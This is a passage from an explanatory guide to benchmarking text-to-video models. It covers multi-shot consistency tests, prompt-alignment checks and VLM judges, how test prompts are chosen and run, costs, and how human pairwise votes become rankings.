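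*MSAVBench* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on 286 prompts with up to 15 shots. It checks whether subjects, backgrounds, style, lighting and colour stay the same across shots, and whether each speaker keeps the same voice. It multiplies the overall score by a penalty for missing shots.

*MSBench* keeps missing shots and inconsistent shots apart. It covers 14 systems and 3,950 videos. All 14 systems received 250 scripts for videos of 4 or 8 seconds, and the nine that can generate 15 seconds at once received 50 longer ones. It makes three comparisons across shots:

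- For people, animals and objects, a VLM rates from 1 to 5 whether shape, colours and clothing stay the same. Changes that the script asks for, or that a new camera angle explains, don't count.
- For backgrounds, the VLM compares only shots that the script places in the same scene.
- For faces, face-recognition software compares each view of a person with the most similar view in the other shot, so that a profile doesn't count against a frontal view.

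A video that should have two shots but has only one can't be inconsistent across shots. *MSBench* therefore reports the share of videos that have at least two shots to compare (for faces, the same person must be recognisable in both) and how consistent those videos are. Each cell below gives that share, followed by the consistency score out of 100.

| System | People and objects | Backgrounds | Faces |
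|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 100.0%, 94.1 | 98.1%, 86.1 | 93.8%, 78.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | 97.7%, 93.1 | 93.5%, 88.6 | 96.3%, 65.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 97.7%, 92.0 | 97.4%, 85.8 | 77.8%, 58.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 87.0%, 91.3 | 82.6%, 88.7 | 79.0%, 57.9 |
| MultiShotMaster | 99.2%, 86.1 | 99.4%, 73.3 | 66.7%, 40.5 |
| VideoGen-of-Thought | 99.2%, 47.4 | 99.4%, 41.6 | 96.3%, 48.1 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 16.8%, 92.5 | 12.3%, 84.9 | 16.0%, 65.4 |

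Multiplying the two numbers for backgrounds gives Veo 3.1 and MultiShotMaster almost the same result, 73.3 and 72.9. But Veo often leaves out a cut and keeps the room consistent when it does cut, while MultiShotMaster nearly always cuts and often changes the room. Hailuo's 92.5 for people and objects comes from fewer than 30 videos, so it is weak evidence of how Hailuo would do on the rest. VideoGen-of-Thought generates each shot separately, so a working test should give it low scores, as this one does.

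Every system except VideoGen-of-Thought scores lowest on faces, partly because of the scale. Face-recognition software gives low similarity scores even to two pictures of the same person, and videos that annotators judged fully consistent averaged only 51.5 out of 100. *MSBench* stretches the scale to compensate, but a video judged fully consistent would still score no more than about 84. Seedance's face score of 78.3 is therefore close to the practical maximum, and its lead over Kling's 58.6 is more informative than the gap between face and clothing scores.

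Kling 3.0's combined consistency score for the three comparisons rose from 68.0 on the 4-second scripts to 77.6 on the 8-second ones and 85.1 on the 15-second ones, and Seedance and MiniMax H3 also improved on longer scripts. This probably doesn't mean that longer videos are easier to keep consistent, because the scripts differ between lengths, and a five-shot script gives a system more chances to produce the two shots that the comparison needs.

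Five annotators rated a sample of the videos on the same questions, and a second VLM judge ranked the systems similarly. For individual videos, the rank correlation with the annotators was 0.46 for people and objects, 0.39 for backgrounds and 0.63 for faces. For whole systems, it was 0.61, 0.85 and 0.68, respectively. The match on individual videos was best for faces, perhaps because the software measures one narrow thing, but the annotators also agreed with one another most on faces and least on backgrounds.

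## How is it checked that the video shows what the prompt asked for?

A video can show the same waiter, tray and café throughout and still have him pouring tea when the prompt asked for something else. Consistency scores would miss this error because they compare frames with one another, not with the prompt. Software that checks prompt alignment compares the text with the video. It can compute one similarity score for the whole prompt, or split the prompt into separate claims and check each one.

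### One score for the whole prompt

The older method uses CLIP, which contains two networks. One turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a picture into a list of the same length. CLIP's developers trained the two together so that a picture and its own caption end up pointing in nearly the same direction. The score for a prompt with embedding p and a frame with embedding f is the cosine of the angle between them:

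score = (p · f) / (|p| × |f|)

If each embedding had only two numbers, a prompt at (3, 4) and a frame at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a frame at (4, −3) would score 0. Software averages the scores of all the frames, so their order doesn't affect the result, as with the aesthetic score. A related network, ViCLIP, embeds several frames of the clip together.

An embedding captures which things a sentence mentions much better than how they relate. "The waiter serves the woman" and "the woman serves the waiter" therefore have similar embeddings, as do "three cups" and "four cups", or a table "with flowers" and one "without flowers". The usual explanation is that CLIP rarely needed the relations in training, because it could pick the right caption for a photo of a waiter and a customer, for example, just by recognising both.

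Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, found that a failed clip is usually a good clip of an easier prompt. When they requested a sandcastle that a wave washes flat, the open model Mochi produced a fine beach and a castle that stood to the end. When they requested a highway with no vehicles, it included vehicles. Such clips contain nearly everything the prompt names, so an embedding score is unlikely to drop much.

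*T2V-CompBench* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well embedding scores match human judgment. For each of seven kinds of prompt, three people rated how well about 90 clips matched the text. The table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and three automatic scores, the last of which is the one Sun and colleagues chose for that kind of prompt.

| What the prompt specifies | CLIP | ViCLIP | Chosen method |
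|---|---|---|---|
| Which object has which colour, shape or texture | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.79 (VLM) |
| A colour or shape that changes | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 (VLM, frame by frame) |
| Position of two objects | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.71 (object detector) |
| Direction of movement | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.54 (point tracker) |
| Who does which action | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.74 (VLM) |
| Interaction between objects | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.59 (VLM) |
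| Number of objects | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.54 (object detector) |

With 90 clips, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance, so CLIP shows no clear link to human ratings on changes, directions, interactions or counts. The figures in the last column are probably a little too high, since Sun and colleagues used these same ratings to choose the method.

### Splitting the prompt into claims

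The alternative is to turn the prompt into statements that are each true or false of the clip. Take a longer version of the waiter prompt: "A waiter pours coffee into a white cup and then sets down the pot, while the camera circles the table." It contains at least six claims:

1. There is a waiter.
2. The cup is white.
3. Coffee runs from the pot into the cup.
4. The waiter sets down the pot.
5. He does so after pouring.
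6. The camera circles the table.

An object detector or a VLM can check the first two claims from a single frame. Claims 3 to 5 need several frames in order. To check the camera movement, software can track points in the background, which should slide past and change perspective as the camera moves round.

Suppose a clip shows a waiter tilting a pot over a white cup, but nothing comes out. He puts the pot down, and the camera never moves. Claims 1, 2 and 4 hold, so the clip scores 3 of 6, or 50%. The missing coffee makes both claims 3 and 5 fail, because he can't set the pot down after pouring if he never pours. An evaluator who skips claim 5 when claim 3 fails would score the clip 3 of 5, or 60%. Both scores also weight all claims equally, although a café owner would mind an empty cup far more than a still camera.

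*VTR-Bench* uses this method for everything in its clips except the written text. GPT-5.6 writes 20 yes-or-no questions for each prompt, people review them, and the open VLM Qwen3.8-27B answers them. On 2,000 answers, the VLM agreed with the majority of three people 92.15% of the time. But answering "yes" every time might have matched people on roughly three-quarters of them, because the sample favoured clips from three models that satisfy 76% to 85% of the questions by the VLM's count.

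### Prompts that combine several things

*T2V-CompBench* has 1,400 prompts, 200 for each kind in the table above. Sun and colleagues took common nouns, verbs and attributes from 1.67 million prompts written by real users and had GPT-4 combine them. Every prompt contains an active verb, so that a still picture can't satisfy it.

The scoring method depends on what the prompt specifies. For "a blue car drives past a white picket fence", a VLM describes the clip, then grades "a blue car" and "a white picket fence" separately. For counts, a frame earns a point only if a detector finds exactly the requested number of objects. For direction, software subtracts the background's movement from the object's, so that a panning camera isn't mistaken for a moving car. For "left of", the detector must place the first object's centre to the left of the second's, and the horizontal gap between the centres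 must exceed the vertical one.

Sun and colleagues tested 23 models. *Causal Dioramas* (2026) reports more recent results for Wan 2.2, an open model from 2025, both alone and with prompts rewritten by the *CAPE-T2V* system (2026).

| Category | Kling 1.0 | PixVerse-V3 | Wan 2.2 | Wan 2.2, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Changing attributes | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
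| Position | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Direction | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Actions | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Interactions | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Counts | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Change over time remains the weakest category. In 2024 no model scored above 0.07 on it, because most of them drew a leaf that stayed green or brown throughout. Progress elsewhere has been slower than the comparison with Kling 1.0 suggests. PixVerse-V3, a commercial model from the original test, averages 0.57 over the seven categories, the same as Wan 2.2 with ordinary prompts.

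Newer models still seem to fail these tests often, though the evidence comes from small samples. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) tested MiniMax H3, released in August 2026, on ten prompts for each of several *VBench-2.0* dimensions. The model scored 50% on changes of position, 50% on the order of motions and 33% on changes of attribute. The four models in the original *VBench-2.0* test failed about 80% of the time on changes of position or colour, so H3 looks like an improvement, but ten prompts per dimension are too few to tell by how much.

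### How often do the checks agree with people?

*CodingVBench* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared VBench's detectors and two VLM judges with human verdicts on whether a clip does what its prompt says. MiniMax H3 generated one clip for each of 120 VBench prompts about actions, positions, objects and colours. For each prompt, two coding agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also each wrote a program to animate the scene. Three people watched all 360 clips and marked a clip as complete only if it met every visible requirement, which gave 359 usable labels.

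The VLM judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the prompt and eight evenly spaced frames from the clip. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated how well a rule that accepts every clip would perform.

| Evaluator | Agreement, all clips | Agreement, code animations | Agreement, MiniMax H3 clips | Failed H3 clips accepted (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every clip | 88.6% | 96.2% | 73.3% | 32 |
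| VBench | 71.6% | 72.4% | 70.0% | 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7% | 95.4% | 87.4% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.9% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 14 |

VBench judged whether clips were complete less accurately than a rule that accepts every clip. People judged 318 of the 359 clips complete, so that rule is right 88.6% of the time without detecting any failures. Most of the gap comes from the animations, where VBench rejected 26% of the completed clips. It accepted 87.5% of Astra's animations and 59.2% of Opus 5.5's, although people judged about 96% of each set complete. Opus 5.5's drawings are simpler, and VBench's recognisers probably work better on clips that look more like real footage.

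Someone comparing video generators can ignore the animations and read the MiniMax H3 column. There, VBench is right on 84 clips, and the rule of accepting every clip is right on 88. The difference comes from the 20 clips that VBench rejected, of which people judged 12 complete. Twenty clips are too few to show that VBench is worse than the rule, but they give no sign that a rejection by VBench means much. Averaging the share of complete clips accepted and the share of failed clips rejected removes the advantage of accepting everything. On that average, the rule gets 50%, VBench 56%, GPT-6.1 Sol 80% and Sonnet 5.5 78%.

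These figures are not VBench's general error rate. Zhu and colleagues chose half of the prompts because VBench had accepted either the animation or the H3 clip and rejected the other. They included no prompts for which VBench had rejected both clips, and it may well have been right in those cases.

VBench's action score comes from a recogniser that checks for the named action, but a clip with the right setting and props can pass even if the action never happens. For the prompt "baby waking up", H3's clip of a baby that stayed asleep scored one, while a clip of an animated baby waking and stretching scored zero. The position score compares the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects but ignores which of them is on the left, so a mirrored clip gets the same score.

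Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by editing the programs behind completed animations, changing one thing at a time. Each row below gives the number of pairs, out of ten, in which the evaluator accepted the original and rejected the edited clip. For the harmless change of hue, it gives the number in which the evaluator accepted both.

| Edit | VBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
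| Actor frozen | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Moving object misses its target | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Camera pans across a frozen actor | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Left and right swapped | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Time reversed | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Only the hue changed | 10 | 9 | 10 |

VBench uses ViCLIP to check camera direction, but ViCLIP's score barely changed when a zoom was reversed, from 0.2854 to 0.2861. Sonnet 5.5 agrees with people slightly more often than Sol does, but Sol notices more of the actions broken by the edits. When Sol received one middle frame instead of eight, its agreement with people fell only from 92.7% to 91.1%, yet it got none of the time-reversed pairs right. The action was complete in most of the 359 clips, so a judge could do well on them without seeing it happen.

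VBench's colour score also skips any clip in which its detector can't find the object. It skipped 98 of 425 MiniMax H3 clips. People checked 15 of the skipped clips, and six did not show the requested object. H3 averages 75.5 on colour over the clips that got a score, and 58.1 if the skipped clips count as zero. The true figure is probably in between.

### Yes-bias and its remedies

On MiniMax H3 clips, both VLM judges err mostly by accepting failures. Sol accepted 96.6% of the clips that completed the task and 37.5% of those that failed. One example was "arranging flowers", in which the flowers and the activity were recognisable but people judged the task incomplete. Inbasekar and colleagues criticise *VBench-2.0* for this tendency, called yes-bias.

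With Sol's error rates, a model that really completes 90% of its prompts would score about 91%, and one that completes 60% would score about 73%, so a 30-point gap would shrink to 18 points.

Inbasekar and colleagues replaced yes-or-no questions with graded ones. For each prompt and quality dimension, a language model writes ten questions, and the judge answers each on a scale from 1 (major failure) to 5 (flawless), where 3 is passable. The judge sees the questions but not the prompt. The questions must cover expected events, likely failures, signs of success and "adversarial probes" for subtle inconsistencies. In the waiter example, a judge might say yes to "Is he pouring coffee?" just because it sees a pot and a cup. A probe might ask how steadily the level in the cup rises while he pours, which the judge can't answer from seeing those objects alone.

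Graded answers can give partial credit to a clip that is nearly right, but scores can still bunch near the top, as the colour scores in the same study did. That study's ranking matched the human one, but its judge, prompts and picture resolution also differed from those of *VBench-2.0*, so the match doesn't show how much the grading helped. An easier precaution is to include questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the waiter is pouring tea, because a judge that always says yes will get them wrong.

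### Text on the screen

If the prompt asks for a menu board that reads "fresh coffee served all day", even one wrong letter is an error. For *T2VTextBench*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) had three students rate ten models on 73 prompts involving text, such as app screens, film titles, formulas and Chinese characters. A clip earned 0 for gibberish, 0.25 if under half of the text was right, 0.5 if 50% to 80% was right, and 1 if it was almost perfect. Sora had the highest average over the six main categories, 0.37, and Kling 1.6 the lowest, 0.01. Over all 73 prompts, which include extra tests of moving and random text, Pika 2.2 led with 0.44. Most models did better on strings of random words than on random letters, which suggests that they had learned whole words rather than spelling.

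Newer tests replace the raters with software. *VTR-Bench* reports the word error rate, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to get the requested text, divided by the number of words requested. If the board reads "fresh coffe served day", one word needs replacing and one is missing, so the rate is 2 / 5, or 0.40. The benchmark caps the rate at 1.

The best of 11 models, Wan 3.0, had a word error rate of 0.250 over 300 prompts. MiniMax H3 followed at 0.447 and Seedance 2.5 at 0.641, while the other eight were between 0.88 and 1. Some of these eight do well on the rest of the prompt. Kling 3.0 satisfied 79% of the questions about scene and motion, as many as Seedance 2.5, but had a word error rate of 0.979. The median prompt has about 100 words and symbols to reproduce, so these rates don't show how a model would do on a single shop sign.

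*TextVBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking text in video is harder than running text-recognition software on each frame. The software may split one slogan into several boxes or read two signs in the wrong order. A word can be right in most frames but briefly change into another. It can also disappear because someone walks in front of the sign, which isn't an error. The method therefore matches each requested text to the sign it belongs on, skips frames in which that sign is out of sight, and scores both accuracy and stability. A vision-language model may choose which box belongs to which text but may not transcribe it, so it can't silently correct the spelling. MiniMax H3 had the best score for text created from a prompt, 68.32 out of 100.

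### Refusals and rewritten prompts

All these methods assume that the video model received the original prompt. Many services first have a language model expand the prompt into a longer description, so the score measures the language model and the video model together. *CAPE-T2V* tested different ways of preparing the prompts in T2V-CompBench. Depending on the method, LTX-2.3 scored between 28% and 53% on counts, and Wan 2.2 between 9% and 31% on changing attributes. Those ranges are wider than most of the gaps between models in the table above.

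A customer may not care which part of the system produced the video, but a comparison can be unfair if only some models have a prompt rewriter. Guo and colleagues turned off prompt enhancement for Dreamina, which came second to last, but ran several of the other models on default settings.

Prompt rewriting can also change what counts as a failure. If a service replaces a brand name or a famous person in the prompt to avoid a legal problem, a checker that uses the original prompt will mark the brand or person as missing, even though the video model may have followed the rewritten prompt exactly.

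When a model refuses a prompt outright, there is no clip to check. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 prompts and follows 81 of the other 90. Its score is 90% if the evaluator leaves out the refusals and 81% if they count as failures, and that choice can change how models rank. Inbasekar and colleagues avoided part of the problem by flagging 276 prompts for copyright or safety and having them changed before the test. This makes the models easier to compare, but the scores can't show how often each one would have refused the original prompts.

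## How are the test prompts chosen and run?

Evaluators can use requests from real users, take captions from existing videos, write prompts according to a plan, or have a language model write them. The 276 prompts that Inbasekar and colleagues flagged for copyright or safety came from a collection of about 1.7 million user requests. A test can only find failures that its prompts provoke, so evaluators can't tell whether a model can spell unless some prompts call for written text in the video.

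### Where the prompts come from

*VidProM* (Wang and Yang, 2024) collects prompts that people sent to the video model Pika on Discord between July 2023 and February 2024. After removing duplicates, requests that included a picture and requests with no surviving video, Wang and Yang had 1,672,243 prompts. Many still asked for nearly the same thing, so they embedded each prompt and removed prompts until no two had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more, which left 1,038,805. *TIP-I2V* is a similar collection for image-to-video models, with over 1.70 million prompts that combine text and a picture.

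Prompts from real users show what people want, but they often make poor tests. One user asked for "a Chinese dragon flying in the city sky, large scene", which gives an evaluator little to check. Another asked Pika, whose clips lasted three seconds, for chicks that explore a magical forest and play until sunset. Prompts written for a three-second model are also a weak guide to what people want from a model that makes 15-second clips with sound.

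Evaluators therefore filter heavily. Inbasekar and colleagues kept about 5,000 of the VidProM prompts, had a language model grade each one for difficulty and for how well it would test each of their 16 dimensions, and ended up with 3,754. A language model also rewrote the prompts to make them cleaner and more difficult. For the test, they drew 50 prompts that scored above 8 out of 10 for suitability on at least five dimensions. People wrote the original prompts, but the final set is no longer a sample of what users ask for.

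Captions of real videos are an older source of prompts. According to *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), the benchmark FETV reuses captions from two collections of real video, MSR-VTT and WebVid, and adds handwritten prompts for scenes that would be unusual in the real world. The added prompts matter because captions describe scenes that have already been filmed, and a model trained on that footage may only have to reproduce it.

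Language models can write any number of prompts at almost no cost, but the prompts tend to be similar. Inbasekar and colleagues give this as a main reason for starting from human prompts. A language model asked for 200 café scenes might put steam and golden morning light in most of them. If a video model's results on any two prompts in a set have a correlation of r, then n prompts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.05, a set of 1,000 prompts carries about as much information as 20 independent prompts.

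The usual remedy is a grid, in which the evaluator decides what each prompt must cover before a person or a model writes it. Bansal and colleagues did this with their 197 actions. A grid guarantees coverage only of what its designers thought of.

### Artificial Analysis's grid

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes rankings of video models based on blind votes between pairs of clips. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, as of December 2026 the text-to-video test has 1,000 prompts for clips with sound and 500 for silent clips. The image-to-video test has the same numbers, with a starting picture for each prompt.

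Every prompt has a use case and a capability. The ten use cases are advertising, retail, live-action film, animation and games, architecture and property, productivity (such as training videos), interface and motion design, everyday consumer clips, social media, and a "frontier" category for work at or beyond the limit of current models. The ten capabilities are:

| Capability | Examples of what the prompts ask for |
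|---|---|
| Physics | Collisions, heat, fracture, optics, cause and effect |
| Complex composition | Counts, positions, several objects interacting, events in order |
| Human anatomy | Walking, fine hand movements, facial expressions, acrobatics |
| Lighting and materials | Shadows, exposure, cloth, hair and fur |
| Several scenes and narrative | Shot transitions, montage, the same person across shots |
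| Camera control | Close-ups, tracking shots, orbits, whip pans |
| Text | Short and long text, text on surfaces that bend |
| Consistency over space and time | Time lapses, objects that disappear from view and return |
| Sound synchronisation | Sound effects, music, sound from outside the picture |
| Dialogue and lip sync | One or several speakers, voiceover against speech on screen |

That makes 100 combinations. Artificial Analysis spreads the prompts evenly over them, so the set with sound should have about ten for each. It also samples the combinations evenly when it pairs clips for a vote. An architect's flythrough therefore counts as much as a social-media clip, although far more people probably make social-media clips. This even mix is unlikely to match any real customer's needs, so the company also publishes rankings by use case and by capability.

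Each prompt must meet a minimum level of complexity, with features such as large movements and several interacting subjects, because the leading models handle simple requests well. The waiter pouring coffee would probably be too easy without a crowded café and a second waiter in his way. For someone who only needs a single cup on a white background, any of the top-ranked models may be good enough.

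A person reviews every prompt before it goes into use. Artificial Analysis retires a prompt when votes show it no longer separates models, or when people no longer write prompts like it. When the company revised its test for video editing, it dropped 17 of 145 prompts. Nine were requests for new footage instead of an edit, and eight no longer separated the models. The company added 89 prompts and stopped counting votes on the retired ones.

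Retiring prompts keeps a test from saturating, but it also widens the measured gaps between models. Suppose models A and B each win half the votes on 40 of 100 prompts, and A wins 70% of the votes on the other 60. A's overall share is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%. If the evaluator retires the 40 prompts that don't separate the two, A's share rises to 70%, though neither model has changed. A lead in such a ranking therefore reflects only the prompts that still cause trouble, and a ranking from January isn't directly comparable with one from December.

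### When developers write their own test

Large developers also have their own prompt sets. Meta published the 1,003 prompts in its Movie Gen Video Bench in 2024, together with its own model's clips, and relied mainly on human votes between pairs of clips. Alibaba's Wan-Bench uses software to score clips on 14 measures and weights the measures according to human preferences. ByteDance's SeedVideoBench relies on expert raters. Meta's approach is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because anyone can give the same prompts to another model and hold a new vote.

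A developer can honestly choose a mix of prompts that favours its own model. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes on multi-shot prompts and 45% on all others. If 10% of the prompts are multi-shot, A gets 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 45% = 47.5% of the votes and loses. If 30% are, it gets 52.5% and wins. A team that has spent a year on multi-shot video will naturally think 30% is reasonable.

Developers have other advantages. They know the prompts during training, know which settings suit their model, and may have tuned its prompt rewriter on similar requests, whereas rival models run on default settings. Developers also choose whether to publish.

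In-house prompt sets are still useful because developers see more failures than anyone else, so their prompts may probe weaknesses that outsiders haven't thought of. Developers can also afford expert raters. A result is most believable when it goes against the developer's interest, for example when its own model loses on some dimension.

### The settings that have to match

Two models can get the same prompt and still not get the same test. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the company's page on its video model, lists output from 3 to 10 seconds long and from 360p to 4K for version 1.1 alone. Artificial Analysis uses one set of defaults for every model:

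| Setting | Default | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 seconds | A longer clip has room for the whole action, but also more time to go wrong |
| Picture | 1080p, widescreen | Raters may prefer the sharper clip whatever it shows |
| Frame rate | 24 per second | More frames make the same movement look smoother |
| Seed | 42, if the service accepts one | Nobody can keep trying until a good clip appears |
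| Prompt rewriting | On if the developer recommends it, otherwise off | The rewriter may add details the user never wrote |
| Guidance (how strongly the prompt steers the result) and number of noise-removal steps | The developer's default | Wrong values can spoil a good model |
| Sound | On or off, with separate rankings | A clip with sound has an advantage over a silent one |

If a model doesn't support a value, the company uses the nearest one and rounds up when two are equally near, so it would choose 30 frames per second over 18. Models that can't reach 10 seconds run at their maximum. This is still somewhat unfair, because a five-second clip may have to fit in the same story as a ten-second one. In the study by Inbasekar and colleagues, Veo 3.1 Fast made clips of about 8 seconds and the other five models about 5. Veo came first, and the extra length may have helped or hurt it.

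A seed makes a model's output repeatable, but it doesn't give two models the same starting point, because each turns the number into noise in its own way. The output is repeatable only while the service keeps the same model at the same address. TrustList, a software directory that restates Google's documentation, reports that from 3 December 2026 requests for Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash will go automatically to version 1.2. After that date, an evaluator who repeats a November test with the same prompt, seed and model name would be testing a different model.

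Test results depend on the host as well as the model, because some companies serve a faster or cheaper variant, often one they have distilled (trained to imitate the original in fewer steps). Artificial Analysis labels these variants "Modified" and may hide them from its default ranking. When a model in its arena moves to a new host, votes on the older clips no longer count.

People tend to prefer whatever is louder, so clips with sound need one more precaution. Artificial Analysis adjusts each clip towards the same loudness with a single volume change, which preserves the model's balance between voices, music and effects. Inbasekar and colleagues ignored sound, though some of their clips had it.

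### One clip per prompt or several

VBench asks for five clips for most prompts, *VBench-2.0* for three and WorldJen for one. These numbers suit different questions.

Suppose model A succeeds 60% of the time on every prompt, while model B always succeeds on 60 prompts out of 100 and always fails on the other 40. With one clip per prompt, both score about 60%. Five clips per prompt would show that A's results vary on the same prompt and B's don't. A user who can try again should choose A, because four attempts give at least one success 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% of the time, whereas trying again never helps with B. Someone who needs hundreds of clips of a kind that B handles, with nobody checking them, should choose B.

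If the question is only which model is better on average, extra prompts are worth more than extra clips. Let the gap between two models vary from prompt to prompt with variance a, and from seed to seed with variance b. With P prompts and K clips per prompt, the variance of the average gap is

a / P + b / (P × K).

Suppose the variance between prompts (a) and the variance between clips of the same prompt (b) are both 1, and the budget is 250 clips per model. Using 250 prompts once each gives the mean score a variance of 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. Using 50 prompts five times each gives 1/50 + 1/250 = 0.024, three times as much. Generating more clips per prompt reduces only the second term, so with 50 prompts the variance can't fall below 1/50 = 0.02.

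Hand-picked samples don't show how often a model succeeds. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a marketing team that generates 50 clips has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one good one. A model that succeeds six times in ten would produce an equally impressive clip, so viewers can't tell the two models apart from a showreel. A showreel does show that the model can produce such a clip, which is worth knowing when the ability is new, but it is almost no help in predicting what a customer will get.

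Selection can also bias a test unintentionally. If an evaluator reruns only the clips that look broken, a model that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 84% of the time after one retry of each failed clip. Dropping prompts has a similar effect. In its editing test, Artificial Analysis rates a model that declines some requests only on the ones it completed, and adds a note to the model's entry.

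### What a run costs

Google listed Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash in October 2026 at $17.50 per million output tokens, the units it bills by, and counted 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. That comes to about $0.10 per second. In November, Nangia announced that version 1.2 would cost 30% less, or about $0.07. At that rate, with clips of 10 seconds, the tests cost:

| Test | Clips per model | Length of video | Cost per model |
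|---|---|---|---|
| VBench | 6,230 | 17.3 hours | $4,360 |
| *VBench-2.0* | 3,209 | 8.9 hours | $2,250 |
| Artificial Analysis, with sound | 1,000 | 2.8 hours | $700 |
| WorldJen | 50 | 8.3 minutes | $35 |

The Artificial Analysis row assumes one clip per prompt. The actual cost would also be higher than the row shows, because the company tests at 1080p, for which TrustList gives a rate of $0.104 per second. That price includes upsampling, which means the service enlarges a smaller picture, so a 1080p test partly measures the quality of the enlargement.

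VBench requires many clips, partly because of its flicker prompts. Inbasekar and colleagues count 946 prompts, which would make 4,730 clips at five each. The flicker prompts need 25 clips each, which adds 1,500 for a total of 6,230. These figures imply 75 flicker prompts, so 8% of the prompts account for 30% of the clips.

WorldJen needs fewer prompts because each one tests up to all 16 dimensions, while most VBench prompts test only one. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that this is also more realistic, since people ask for a moving camera, a certain light and a physical event in the same sentence. But when a prompt tests many things, the cause of a failure is harder to identify. If the coffee misses the cup while the camera circles the table, it isn't clear whether the model can't generate pouring correctly at all or only fails when the camera is also moving.

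Using fewer prompts also makes the ranking less certain. Inbasekar and colleagues found that rankings from 20 of their prompts had an average correlation of 0.944 with the ranking from all 50, using a VLM's scores. However, their six models included one very weak one and two clearly strong ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Even 50 prompts were not enough for the VLM's scores to separate the top two. Comparing two close rivals takes more prompts, and usually more votes, than ranking models that range from the best commercial systems to a small open model.

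For small prompt sets, generating the video is no longer the main expense. Generating clips for the 50 WorldJen prompts on six models would cost about $210 at the current rate. Raters spent at least seven and a half hours voting on those clips, because they had to watch for ten seconds before each of their 2,696 choices.

### Public or private prompts

When the prompts are public, anyone can rerun the test, add a new model to an old comparison, or notice an ambiguous prompt. Rädsch and colleagues could find the faulty prompts in Physics-IQ only because the test was open to inspection. With a private set, outsiders have to trust that the prompts are fair, clear and relevant to their needs.

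Developers can fit their models to a public prompt set without copying its prompts into the training data. They can collect footage that resembles the prompts, tune the prompt rewriter on them, or release whichever version of the model scores best. Wang and Yang recommend VidProM both for evaluating models and for training new ones. A developer who follows both recommendations will get a score that partly measures memory, even if they didn't mean to cheat.

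An evaluator can look for signs that a model was trained on the test prompts by comparing its scores on public prompts and similar new ones. If one model drops from 80 on the public prompts to 70 on the new ones, while its rivals drop only from 75 to 74, its public score is probably inflated. The new prompts must match the old ones in difficulty, which is easier when prompts are built from a grid than when they are collected from user requests.

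Private prompts don't stay entirely private either, because the vendor of a commercial model has to receive them to make the clips. Google says it uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from paying customers. Private prompts are therefore safer with a paid account, though keeping them private still depends on the vendor's terms.

Evaluators can make memorising test prompts less useful by replacing them regularly, without keeping the whole test secret. Artificial Analysis publishes its categories and rules and refreshes the prompts. Developers can still prepare for categories such as lip sync or whip pans, but doing so may simply make their models better at them. Once the prompts have changed, outsiders can't repeat an earlier test unless the evaluator publishes the retired prompts.

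## How do human votes become a ranking?

Once the models have generated their clips, human raters can score one clip at a time, often from 1 to 5, or vote for the better of two clips, as arenas do.

### One clip or two?

A rating scale requires raters to keep a standard in mind. If a waiter in a clip pours well but his face looks slightly waxy, a rater might give the clip a 4 at first and a 3 after a run of excellent clips. Another rater might never give a 5. In a pairwise vote, the rater only has to notice which of the two waiters' faces looks waxier.

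Most researchers who use human raters have them compare pairs of clips. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024), reviewed 89 papers on video generation, of which 44 relied on automatic scores alone. Of the rest, nearly 70% used comparisons and 17 used scales of three or five points. Zhang, Ma and colleagues recommend comparing pairs because scales need detailed instructions and still tend to produce noisier answers.

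Pairs take more work, though. Six models and 50 prompts produce 300 clips to rate but 750 pairs to compare, and each comparison means watching two clips. A vote also doesn't measure how good either clip is on its own. If both clips show a waiter with three arms, one of them still wins. ByteDance could report what share of each model's clips were acceptable because its raters used a scale, and no number of pairwise votes could have shown that. A scale is therefore better suited to deciding whether a model is good enough for a job. Arenas use pairs because they publish rankings, which only need to show which models are better than others.

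### From wins to strengths

The simplest way to rank models is by the share of votes each one wins, but that share depends on its opponents. A model compared mostly with weak models will win more often than an equally good one compared mostly with strong models.

The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each model i a strength pᵢ, a positive number, and assumes that the chance of i beating j is

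P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If one model has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the first should win 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the votes between them. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. With those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose people have voted on four models. A beat B in 60 of 100 votes, B beat C in 60 of 100, and D beat C in 55 of 100. Nobody has compared any other pair.

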